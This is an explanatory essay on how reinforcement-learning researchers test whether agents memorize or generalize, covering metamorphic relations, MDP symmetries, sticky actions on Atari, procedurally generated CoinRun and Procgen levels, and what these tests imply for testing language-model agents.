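# Varied levels, altered observations and relabelled actions: what reinforcement-learning generalization tests teach about testing language-model agents

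## Memorization, generalization and tests built on an expected relation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward and a new view of its surroundings, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. The best-known successes are in games such as Go, chess and those for the Atari 2600 console. From about 2015, researchers examined more closely what these agents had learned. A high-scoring agent might have learned a skill that carries over to similar situations, or it might have memorized the one game, or the few levels, on which it trained.

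In most tests designed to distinguish memorization from generalization, researchers change the game in a controlled way, leave the agent unchanged, and compare its scores on the two versions. Developers now run tests of the same design on language-model agents, which plan, call tools and edit code. Every such test relies on a claim about how the two scores should relate, and that claim needs justification.

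### Environments, policies and observations

An environment is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

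The agent often sees only an observation, which an observation function produces from the true state. In a video game, for example, the state is the contents of the machine's memory and the observation is the picture on the screen. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, based on either the latest observation alone or the whole history. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

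Testing generalization requires a family of environments. The survey defines one by adding a context, which is a seed, an ID or a list of parameters that determines the agent's level and stays fixed throughout the episode. With procedural generation, where an algorithm builds each level from a random seed, the family can be arbitrarily large.

### Why a training score settles so little

One policy could be a lookup table that pairs every observation met in training with a good action, and another could be a general rule that picks the same actions for those observations. The two would behave identically throughout training and earn identical scores, so they can't be told apart by their training scores.

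Real agents can behave almost like the lookup table. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes, where the task was to collect objects worth positive reward and avoid those worth negative reward. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but results on unseen mazes differed widely, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on all three maze types.

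A second experiment gives stronger evidence of memorization. The researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward and kept the flips fixed for each training maze. When the probability of a flip is one half, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value, so a good training score can only come from memory. With small training sets, the agents still scored near the optimum. Even on 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they earned much more than an untrained agent would.

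The standard remedy is to hold some levels back and measure the generalization gap:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's average return on the training levels and $J_{\text{test}}$ is its average return on unseen levels from the same distribution, with no further training. An agent that averages 9 in training and 6 on new levels has a gap of 3. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, so *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the gap only as a supplement to the test score. A small gap can also mean that the test levels were easier.

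The definition of memorization depends partly on what "the environment" includes. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, describe two ways an agent can fail to generalize. It may learn a few random seeds of a single game and fail on all the others, or handle every seed of that game and fail on a similar game. A test for the first failure will not detect the second.

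### Testing without a right answer

Software engineers had met a related difficulty years earlier. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, but many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes building a new test from one the program has apparently passed, then checking whether the two results are related as they would be if the program were correct.

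One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the reported path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the distance from $y$ to $x$, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still does not know the true distance.

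Another example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Exchanging two equations should leave the solution unchanged, so the output should be invariant. Exchanging two columns of coefficients, which amounts to renaming two unknowns, should swap the same two entries of the solution. Here the output should be equivariant, meaning that it changes in the way that matches the change in the input. Chen and his co-authors give a program with a faulty step that solves one three-equation system correctly but fails when two of the equations are exchanged. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have exposed the fault, because that answer was correct.

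The original test is now the source case, the transformed one is the follow-up case, and the stated connection between their results is a metamorphic relation. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, write the two-case form as

$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

If inputs $x$ and $y$ are related by $r_i$, then program $P$'s outputs on them must be related by $r_o$. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives a general form that allows any number of source and follow-up inputs and lets the tester use the source outputs to build the follow-ups.

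If a program's outputs break the expected relation, the program has a fault, provided the relation is necessary for correctness. But satisfying the relation is little evidence that the outputs are correct. For example, a path-finder that answers "7" to every question passes the exchange test.

When testing an agent, the tester has to decide what counts as the output. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats states as inputs and the chosen actions as outputs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for language-model agents, compares the final state of the system. For example, two wordings of a request should result in the same meeting being booked, whatever steps the agent took. The game experiments mostly compare returns.

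A game's score shows whether the agent succeeded but not how, so the tester still lacks an oracle for how it succeeded. The second run provides evidence about that. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) draws a similar distinction for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, with conventional checks suited to testing whether the robot completed the task and metamorphic relations to testing how it did so.

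### Symmetries

Testers can sometimes derive a trustworthy relation from knowledge of the domain. Gross and colleagues suggest that if a tester doubles gravity, an agent landing a spaceship should use more thrust. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about good landings. For one class of changes, however, the relation between the two environments is a theorem.

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the theory for agents that see the full state, and Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a version that includes observations. Theirs is for teams of agents. For a single agent it comes to this. Take two environments $E$ and $E'$ with the same number of steps per episode. Let $f_O$ be a bijection (a one-to-one pairing with nothing left over)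 from the observations of $E$ to those of $E'$, and $f_A$ a bijection between their actions. A third bijection, $f_S$, pairs up the underlying states. The two environments are the same task under different names if, for all states, actions and observations,

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T'(f_S(s') \mid f_S(s), f_A(a))$$
$$R(s, a) = R'(f_S(s), f_A(a))$$
$$Z(o \mid s, a) = Z'(f_O(o) \mid f_S(s), f_A(a))$$
$$b(s) = b'(f_S(s))$$

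where $Z$ gives the probability of each observation on arriving in state $s$ after action $a$, and $b$ the probability of each starting state. In words, transitions, rewards, observations and starting positions all match once the names are translated. Mathematicians call such a map an isomorphism, or an automorphism when it leads from an environment back to itself. "Symmetry" will do for both.

A policy $\pi$ for $E$ can be translated into a policy $f\pi$ for $E'$. Given an observation in $E'$, $f\pi$ translates it back with the inverse of $f_O$, uses $\pi$ to choose an action, and translates that action forward with $f_A$. If $\pi$ uses its history, $f\pi$ translates the history back too.

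The translated policy earns exactly the same expected return. Consider any complete episode in $E$. Its probability is a product: the chance of the starting state, then at each step the chance that the policy picks that action, the chance of the next state and the chance of the next observation. Translate the episode into $E'$ and each factor has an equal counterpart, the policy's factors by the construction of $f\pi$ and the rest by the four conditions. So the translated episode is exactly as probable, and its rewards are the same. Summing over all episodes gives

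$$J_{E'}(f\pi) = J_E(\pi)$$

The best achievable returns in $E$ and $E'$ are therefore equal. The best policy for $E$, once translated, achieves the same return in $E'$, so the best return in $E'$ is at least as high. Because the maps are invertible, the same argument applies in the other direction.

For example, suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 2, sees the number of its cell, and has two actions, "left" and "right". Moving left in cell 1 does nothing. Moving from cell 4 into cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after ten steps. In the twin environment the cells and their numbers are unchanged, but "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. So $f_S$ and $f_O$ change nothing and $f_A$ swaps the two action names. The conditions hold, since "right" in the original and "left" in the twin both lead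 from cell 2 to cell 3, and both earn the reward in cell 4.

The policy "always right" reaches the goal in three steps and earns 1, the maximum possible return. Its translation, "always left", also earns 1 in the twin. A policy that flips a fair coin at each step translates into itself and has the same expected return, below 1, in both.

A tester rarely has to search for such symmetries, because they can pick a renaming and build the twin from it. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) proves that the search is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. The tester does have to keep the renaming reversible. If a new picture makes two situations look alike that the agent could previously tell apart, $f_O$ is no longer a bijection and the best achievable return may fall. *Observational Overfitting in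 Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) keeps one environment fixed and varies only its observation function. One of its experiments uses transformations chosen to preserve all the information the agent needs.

### Equal best returns and equal scores

Without translation, the original agent presses "right" in the twin corridor, walks into the wall at cell 1 and stays there. Its score drops from 1 to 0, even though the twin corridor is provably the same task.

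The test result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns $f\pi$ and the test ran $\pi$. The two corridors have equal best returns, but that is a fact about the environments, so requiring one unmodified agent to score equally in both needs a separate justification.

A policy can meet the demand by being equivariant, meaning that it is its own translation, $f\pi = \pi$. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) use the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the mirror image of any situation, a pole falling right becomes a pole falling left, and the correct push also reverses. An ordinary network is not guaranteed to have this property, so they built it into the network's weights. The resulting agents learned faster than unconstrained ones on cart-pole, a grid world and Pong.

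The same demand is unreasonable for the swapped corridor. The observations are identical in both versions, so a policy that looks only at the current cell can be equivariant only if it chooses "left" and "right" with equal probability everywhere. The swap relabels the actions without any visible sign, so an agent could detect it only by trying an action and remembering what happened.

Suppose instead that the agent sees a picture of the corridor with a flag on the goal, and the tester mirrors the picture along with the actions. The flag now stands at the left end, and "left" moves the agent towards it. The policy "always right" fails again, but "step towards the flag" earns 1 in both versions. The tester can reasonably require equal scores here, because a single policy is best in both versions and the picture shows everything that policy needs.

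Irpan and Song turned this condition into a design rule, the principle of unchanged optimality: one policy should exist that is optimal in every training and test environment. Their example of a violation is a simulated robot under altered gravity. If the robot observes only its joints' current positions and velocities, it cannot work out the gravity, yet the best action depends on it. The spaceship relation above is also subject to this rule, since an agent can hardly adjust its thrust to gravity it cannot detect. Irpan and Song suggest including the altered quantity in the observation or giving the policy its recent history.

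If the flag stood on the right in every training level, always going right was a perfect solution to the training problem, and nothing in training favoured the broader rule. Even if the mirrored corridor is a fair test, failing it shows how narrow the learned behaviour is, not that the learning algorithm malfunctioned.

### Twins and samples

Mirroring a corridor gives a paired test, which compares an agent's results on the original and its mirror image. Both have the same best return, so even a single mismatch is informative unless it comes from noise between repeated runs.

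When an agent is tested on freshly generated levels, only the averages have an expected relation, because a new level has no counterpart in the training set and may be harder or easier than any level there. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a procedurally generated platform game called CoinRun and draws training and test levels from the same distribution, so the gap between average performance on the two sets can measure overfitting. If a policy is fixed before two samples of levels are drawn, its expected average is the same on both. A trained policy depends on the first sample, and the gap measures how much that dependence helped. A procedural test is therefore a metamorphic relation only in a statistical sense, and it requires many levels. For an agent that solves 80% of levels, two samples of 100 levels each will typically differ by five or six percentage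 points by chance.

The two kinds of test catch different failures. If corridors of every length from 5 to 50 cells have the flag on the right and allow enough time to reach it, an agent that always moves right has a generalization gap of exactly zero. But it fails the first time it is tested on a mirrored corridor. Conversely, an agent whose network has mirror symmetry built in might memorize ten corridors. It would pass every mirror test on those ten and could still fail on an eleventh.

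## Adding randomness to deterministic games

In a deterministic game, the same actions always produce the same result, so an agent can memorize a sequence of button presses that once earned a high score and repeat it without using what is on the screen. This is called open-loop behaviour, and early experiments on Atari games rewarded it.

Many of these experiments used the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform from 2013 that lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games through an emulator (software that imitates the console). Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that nearly every game on the platform began each episode in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. The platform included code to remove small differences in memory and timers after a reset.

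People who played on the original console had more variety. The hardware offered no source of randomness, and *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Some games advanced a number generator once per frame, even on the title screen, so the "random" events depended on when the person started playing. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness. A program that starts on the same frame and repeats the same moves gets the same events every time.

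### The Brute

To show how far memorization could go, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm some of them had introduced in 2015 to exploit the games' determinism.

The Brute records each episode as a history, a sequence of actions, each followed by the resulting screen and reward. Histories that begin identically share a path, so they form a tree with the start of the game at its root. Each node stands for one history, so the Brute treats two different histories as unrelated even if they lead to the same position in the game.

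When an episode ends, the Brute works backwards from the last step to the root and updates the value of each action it took. In a deterministic game, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

where $r(h,a)$ is the reward received, $h'$ is the history extended by that action and its result, and $b$ ranges over the possible next actions. At the end of an episode the second term is zero. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the maximum ignores them. The result is the best total that the Brute has found from that point on, which is a lower bound on what is possible. One trial of each action is enough, because a second trial would turn out the same way.

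In the next episode the Brute starts at the root and chooses the highest-value action at each node, which replays the best trajectory found so far. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, though less often at nodes it has visited many times. Suppose "left, fire" earns 10 points in one episode and "left, right" earns 30 in a later one. The value of opening with "left" rises from 10 to 30, and the Brute repeats "left, right" until a random action leads to a higher score.

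The Brute's tree includes screens, so in principle it can choose actions based on what is on the screen. But in a deterministic game the same actions always produce the same screens, so replaying the best path means repeating a fixed list of button presses. This was enough to beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in the 2015 evaluation, which used a different scoring protocol.

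### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy, sticky actions, makes the console sometimes repeat the previous action. If the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the action that the emulator executes is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The experiments used a repeat probability $\varsigma$ of 0.25, so on each frame there is a one-in-four chance that the old action continues. The probability that it continues for exactly $k$ extra frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, so a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The agents chose an action only once every five frames, so the chance that a choice had no effect during its five frames was about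 one in a thousand.

A player who watches the screen can usually adjust to such small delays, but one that replays a memorized list can't. If the list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Once a delay alters the screen, the Brute is in a history that may not be in its tree. If it isn't, all the actions at the new node have a value of minus infinity, and the Brute breaks ties at random, so it presses buttons at random from then on.

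Machado and colleagues wanted a rule that required no changes to the emulator and did not make the games harder for agents that did not rely on determinism. They report no experiment comparing 0.25 with other values, so the number is best seen as a convention. Other researchers adopted it, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used it in all its experiments.

### Results on five games

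The comparison included two ordinary learning methods. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the last four frames. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST estimates values as a linear function of hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. The figures below are means over 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ), and five for DQN.

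| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

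Asterix and Space Invaders give the clearest evidence. In the deterministic versions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN, so ranking agents by score would have put the memorizer first. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by more than 95% on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN's fell by 11% on Asterix and rose by 2% on Space Invaders.

On the other three games, the Brute was weak even before randomness was added. It scored 1.1 on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and both learning methods scored about 32, so its fall to zero there is hardly informative. Its scores on Seaquest and Beam Rider fell by large amounts, but it was already behind both learning methods on those games.

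The Brute was weak on these games because its search missed high-scoring fixed action sequences. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, which saves promising emulator states, returns to them directly, explores from there and stores the best action sequence found. Its stored sequences beat the average human score on all 55 games tested. They scored 34 on Freeway, the maximum, and 539,456 on Seaquest. Go-Explore had large advantages over the Brute, including the ability to restore saved states and about 40 times as many frames. Even so, its results show how high an agent could score on deterministic Atari games without looking at the screen.

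Adding randomness somewhat lowered the scores of the ordinary learning methods. Sarsa(λ) lost between 10% and 19% on every game except Freeway, and its drop on Space Invaders is more than seven times the standard error, too large to be noise. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for this kind of research, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, though Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

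Some loss is to be expected, because sticky actions are not a symmetry that preserves the best achievable return. Even with random repeats, the console receives a sequence of button presses, and no sequence can outscore the best one in the deterministic game. For an agent that can choose on every frame, the best achievable return therefore can't rise but may fall. A modest drop might mean that the game has become harder or that the agent had relied partly on determinism, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Added difficulty can't explain the Brute's collapse on Asterix, though, because DQN scored ten times as much under the same rule.

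All these scores are now very old, and agents can evidently score much higher despite sticky actions. DQN averaged about 2,900 on sticky Asterix after 200 million frames, whereas *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports about 843,000 for an agent called MEME after the same number of frames.

Each algorithm was trained from scratch under the condition in which it was scored, so the comparison shows which learning methods need a deterministic game, but not whether a DQN agent trained in the deterministic version had memorized part of a route. Answering that would require a zero-shot test, in which the agent trains without the randomness and is then scored with it, without further training.

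Hausknecht and Stone had already run such a test on neural networks produced by simulated evolution. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT had evolved with a random action substituted 0.5% of the time. Across 61 games, randomly repeating actions severely reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT's.

### Random starts and random actions

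Researchers had tried other sources of randomness before sticky actions. The team that introduced DQN began each test episode with a random number of no-ops, which are actions that do nothing. Another group started episodes from positions sampled from a human's game.

Both methods change where the episode begins and leave everything after that deterministic. With up to 30 no-ops, there are at most 31 different starts. With more training but no new skill, a method like the Brute can store a good trajectory for each start and use the opening screens to tell which one to follow. Machado and colleagues therefore judged that Brute-like methods would still perform well under either scheme, but they gave no scores for this. They also noted that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

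Random starts can expose an agent that memorized one opening, but not if the agent can train on the same set of starts. When Hausknecht and Stone added up to 499 no-ops, memorizing-NEAT's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero both times, but that agent had evolved with only one starting state. The random starts also considerably harmed randomized-NEAT's performance, so they were a poor way to tell the two agents apart.

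Another drawback of human starts is that scores from different positions may not be comparable. A player can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not from a position late in the game.

Uniformly random actions break up a memorized sequence. Replacing 0.5% of actions was enough to derail memorizing-NEAT. But random actions can also make an agent that is playing well lose a life. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, and a single random hop can send the character over the edge. Sticky actions can only continue an action that the agent chose earlier, so an agent approaching the edge can switch to a no-op before it lands, and the dangerous move will very probably have stopped by then.

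### Reacting to events and knowing the level

Sticky actions test whether an agent's success depends on reacting to what happens. The one exception, Hausknecht and Stone point out, is a policy that always chooses the same action, because repeating that action changes nothing. A policy that always moves right in a straight corridor would pass, even though it is open-loop.

More importantly, an agent can react well to small disturbances and still know only one level. In Go-Explore's second stage, for example, Ecoffet and colleagues used the stored sequences as demonstrations to train neural networks to play under sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms and collecting keys, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 24,758 for the stored sequences. The policies no longer depended on exact repetition, but they were trained and tested on the same rooms,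 so their scores don't show how well they would play in new ones. Agents can memorize whole levels despite this kind of randomness.

Some fixed sequences cannot be the basis for a reactive policy. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. With enough attempts from saved states, the search will find a lucky series of moves between the cars and select it over the longer route across a bridge. On another day the cars will be in different places, and there may be no reliable way to cross without the bridge. Randomness during testing would show both that the robot had memorized its moves and that its plan was bad.

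### Replayed commands in software

A software agent can behave much like the Brute. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting in a test copy of a calendar app, and the tester restores the app to the same state before every run. If the agent has stored the commands from one successful attempt, it can replay them and succeed each time without reading the screen. But it will fail if a page loads slowly or someone else has taken the slot.

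Sticky actions transfer badly to language-model agents. A repeated joystick action lasts a sixtieth of a second and the player can usually correct for it, whereas a single software command can complete a whole transaction. Repeating "open the calendar" is harmless, but repeating "send payment" may pay a bill twice, and on a live system the money may be hard to recover. If the payment service rejects duplicates, the repeat has no effect and doesn't test how the agent handles randomness.

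Using a sandbox protects real money but does not make the test valid. After a duplicate payment, the agent has to notice the error and obtain a refund, which the original task never required. This violates Machado and colleagues' condition for sticky actions that the randomness should not make the task harder for an agent that reacts to events. A lower score might then reflect poor accounting skills instead of replay.

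Disturbances that a reactive agent can easily handle are closer to the original design. The tester could delay a response, or make a request to read a file fail once and succeed on the second try. Machado and colleagues observe that unpredictable communication delays discourage reliance on determinism but make results hard to reproduce. Generating the delays from a recorded random seed would reduce that problem. The tester could also rearrange the files or appointments before each run, but if there were only a few arrangements, an agent could store a separate list of commands for each, as the Brute can for a few dozen starting states.

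## Testing on levels the agent has never seen

An agent that can memorize a solution for each of a few arrangements can do the same for a few game levels, even if the levels contain some randomness. Testing the agent on levels it has never seen checks for this directly. Procedural generation makes new levels easy to produce, and from 2018 several groups used it to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it learns to play the game in general and not only those levels.

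### From a seed to a level

The seed fixes all of the random-looking choices that a level generator makes, so one seed always gives the same level.

CoinRun's level generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3. It then picks the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear, with odds that depend on the difficulty. The player starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. There are $2^{32}$ (about four billion) possible seeds.

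Researchers use different seeds for training and testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows a now common split, with seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds from 200 upwards for testing. The agent sees the picture but not the seed. Levels with higher seeds are no harder on average, so the training and test levels are samples from the same distribution.

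A score on generated levels tests generalization only if the agent did not train on those levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, trains agents on 200 fixed levels and reports their returns on the same 200. This is a reasonable way to compare how fast algorithms learn, but an agent could score very well by memorizing all 200 levels.

### How many levels CoinRun needed

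*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, whatever the size of its set. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time. The agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and used either a small three-layer network or a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with each score averaged over 10,000 episodes.

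| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. The researchers describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000, where its success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. That gap is small, but it is about twice the 0.8-point gap for agents trained on unlimited levels, which had no fixed set to overfit to.

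As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap between the small network's scores on training levels and new levels shrank by 31 points. About 21 points came from better scores on new levels and about 10 from worse scores on training levels. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much of the change came from each. IMPALA kept its training score near 98% and had almost closed the gap by 4,000 levels, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as the game.

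The agent needed far more training levels in a second game, RandomMazes, where it has to find a goal while seeing only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. With 16,000 training mazes, the IMPALA agent solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones. The gap was still sizeable with 20,000 and disappeared only at about 128,000. Zhang and colleagues used smaller mazes that the agent could see in full, and these required far fewer training levels. In the simplest type, an empty room, about 100 levels were enough for agents to do similarly well on old and new levels, while the type with tunnels required more than 1,000.

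### Sixteen games

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

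Training agents on level sets of all those sizes takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version of the games. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalize. A gap on the standard Procgen test therefore partly reflects a deliberate shortage of levels. It is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how an agent would do after training on as many levels as its developer could generate.

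In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, training scores also rose as the set grew. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. A lookup table would also be harder to fit, since every new level would need new entries. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels. A larger set contains more levels that teach skills the agent can use on its other training levels.

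In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on more levels of CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins per level, scored higher on new levels. With 100 training levels, the average score was 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600, the scores were 10.4 and 8.9, and with unlimited levels they were 16.0 and 15.9. A plausible explanation for the lower training score at 1,600 levels is that there were too many for the agent to memorize well but too few to teach it the full range of skills.

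### A fixed sequence of levels

In these experiments, each episode took place on a level drawn at random from the training set. In many commercial games, however, the player always starts on level one and reaches level two only by finishing level one. Cobbe and colleagues tested what agents learn from that arrangement.

The researchers put levels from the easier version of the Procgen games in a fixed order. Every training episode began on the same first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and any failure ended the episode. There was no limit on the number of levels, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. The researchers meant this setup to approximate how agents train on Atari games.

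For the test, Cobbe and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the fixed order of levels with a random sequence in each episode. During training, agents had become competent at the first several levels in most games, and their scores had risen. On random sequences, the agents did so badly that the researchers concluded they had learned almost nothing about the wider distribution of levels. The researchers call the training curves "an illusion of meaningful progress".

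The training curve was misleading because the agent could attempt each level repeatedly before passing it. An agent that went from failing on level three to reaching level eight seemed to be getting better at the game, since levels four to eight had all been new to it at some point. However, it had to pass seven levels to practise the eighth, so most of its experience came from the start of the sequence. Its training set was in effect about 20 levels, and agents in the main experiment had overfitted strongly even with 100.

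The scoring makes the contrast look larger than it would on single levels. Suppose an agent completes each new level with probability $p$, independently of the others. Since the first failure ends the episode, the expected number of completed levels is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An agent that completes 90% of levels gets through nine on average before failing, while one that completes half gets through only one. An agent can therefore score low on random sequences and still have some skill on individual levels. The experiment also changed the order of the levels and the number the agent met at the same time. Training on the same 20 levels in random order would show how much the order matters.

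Neither point makes the training score a valid measure of skill. If an Atari agent gets further into a game after more training, that is the same kind of evidence as these agents' training scores.

### Random rewards

Researchers can also study memorization by removing the pattern an agent could learn, as Zhang and colleagues did with the flipped rewards in their mazes. With a flip probability of one half, the best agents still scored about 2.0 out of a possible 2.1 on 1,000 training mazes of the simplest type, and about 1.2 on 10,000 such mazes.

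Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on simulated physical tasks and got a different result. In one of these, the pole-balancing task Cartpole, they divided the pole's possible angles into three ranges. With a chosen probability, they multiplied the reward in each range by a random number between −1 and 1. The same seed always gave the same number. They then scored the agents on the original reward.

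Agents trained on a single seed learned the random rewards, while agents trained on 100 seeds instead learned the true reward from whatever part of it remained. The 100-seed agents' performance collapsed only when all three ranges had random multipliers, leaving no true signal. The pattern was similar in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box.

The Cartpole result is weaker than it looks. The original task gives one point for every step the pole stays up. As Zhang, Ballas and Pineau note, an agent that prolongs the episode to collect any positive reward will also do well on the original task, even if that reward is random. Thrower doesn't have this problem.

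Agents could not memorize 100 seeds in one study but could memorize 1,000 mazes in the other. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the failure with 100 seeds to the network's lack of capacity. In Cartpole, the agent probably also failed because it could not tell which seed it was on. A seed there sets only the starting position, and the agent sees only four numbers for the position and motion of the cart and pole. The same angle can earn a reward under one seed and a penalty under another. In a maze, the agent can identify the seed from the layout on the screen. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also gave random labels to 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart, and a larger network memorized them all.

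Tests with random rewards measure how much a network can memorize when there is no pattern to learn, but they don't show that it will memorize when there is one. Zhang and colleagues found that enlarging one type of network raised its score on 10,000 random-reward mazes from 1.2 to 1.6, but with ordinary rewards the larger network did just as well on new mazes as the smaller one.

### Why randomness failed in the mazes and helped in CoinRun

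Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether randomness helps with overfitting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that sticky actions and random starting positions could neither prevent serious overfitting nor reliably detect it. In CoinRun, random actions improved generalization more than any standard remedy for overfitting that the researchers tried.

The maze study used randomness in two ways, one of which was to check for overfitting in agents that had trained without randomness. The researchers scored these agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both, and compared the results with scores on new mazes. Agents that had overfitted badly still scored high on the training mazes, so the added randomness didn't reveal the overfitting.

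The recorded paths of individual agents help to explain this. One agent that had trained on 10 tunnel mazes stayed in one corner of an unseen maze until time ran out. In a training maze, sticky actions knocked it off course several times, but it corrected itself and collected everything of value. The researchers describe its memory as a "soft" lookup table. A sticky action moves the agent by only a cell or so, to a place it has probably visited before, but when the agent started the same maze from a distant position, it got stuck.

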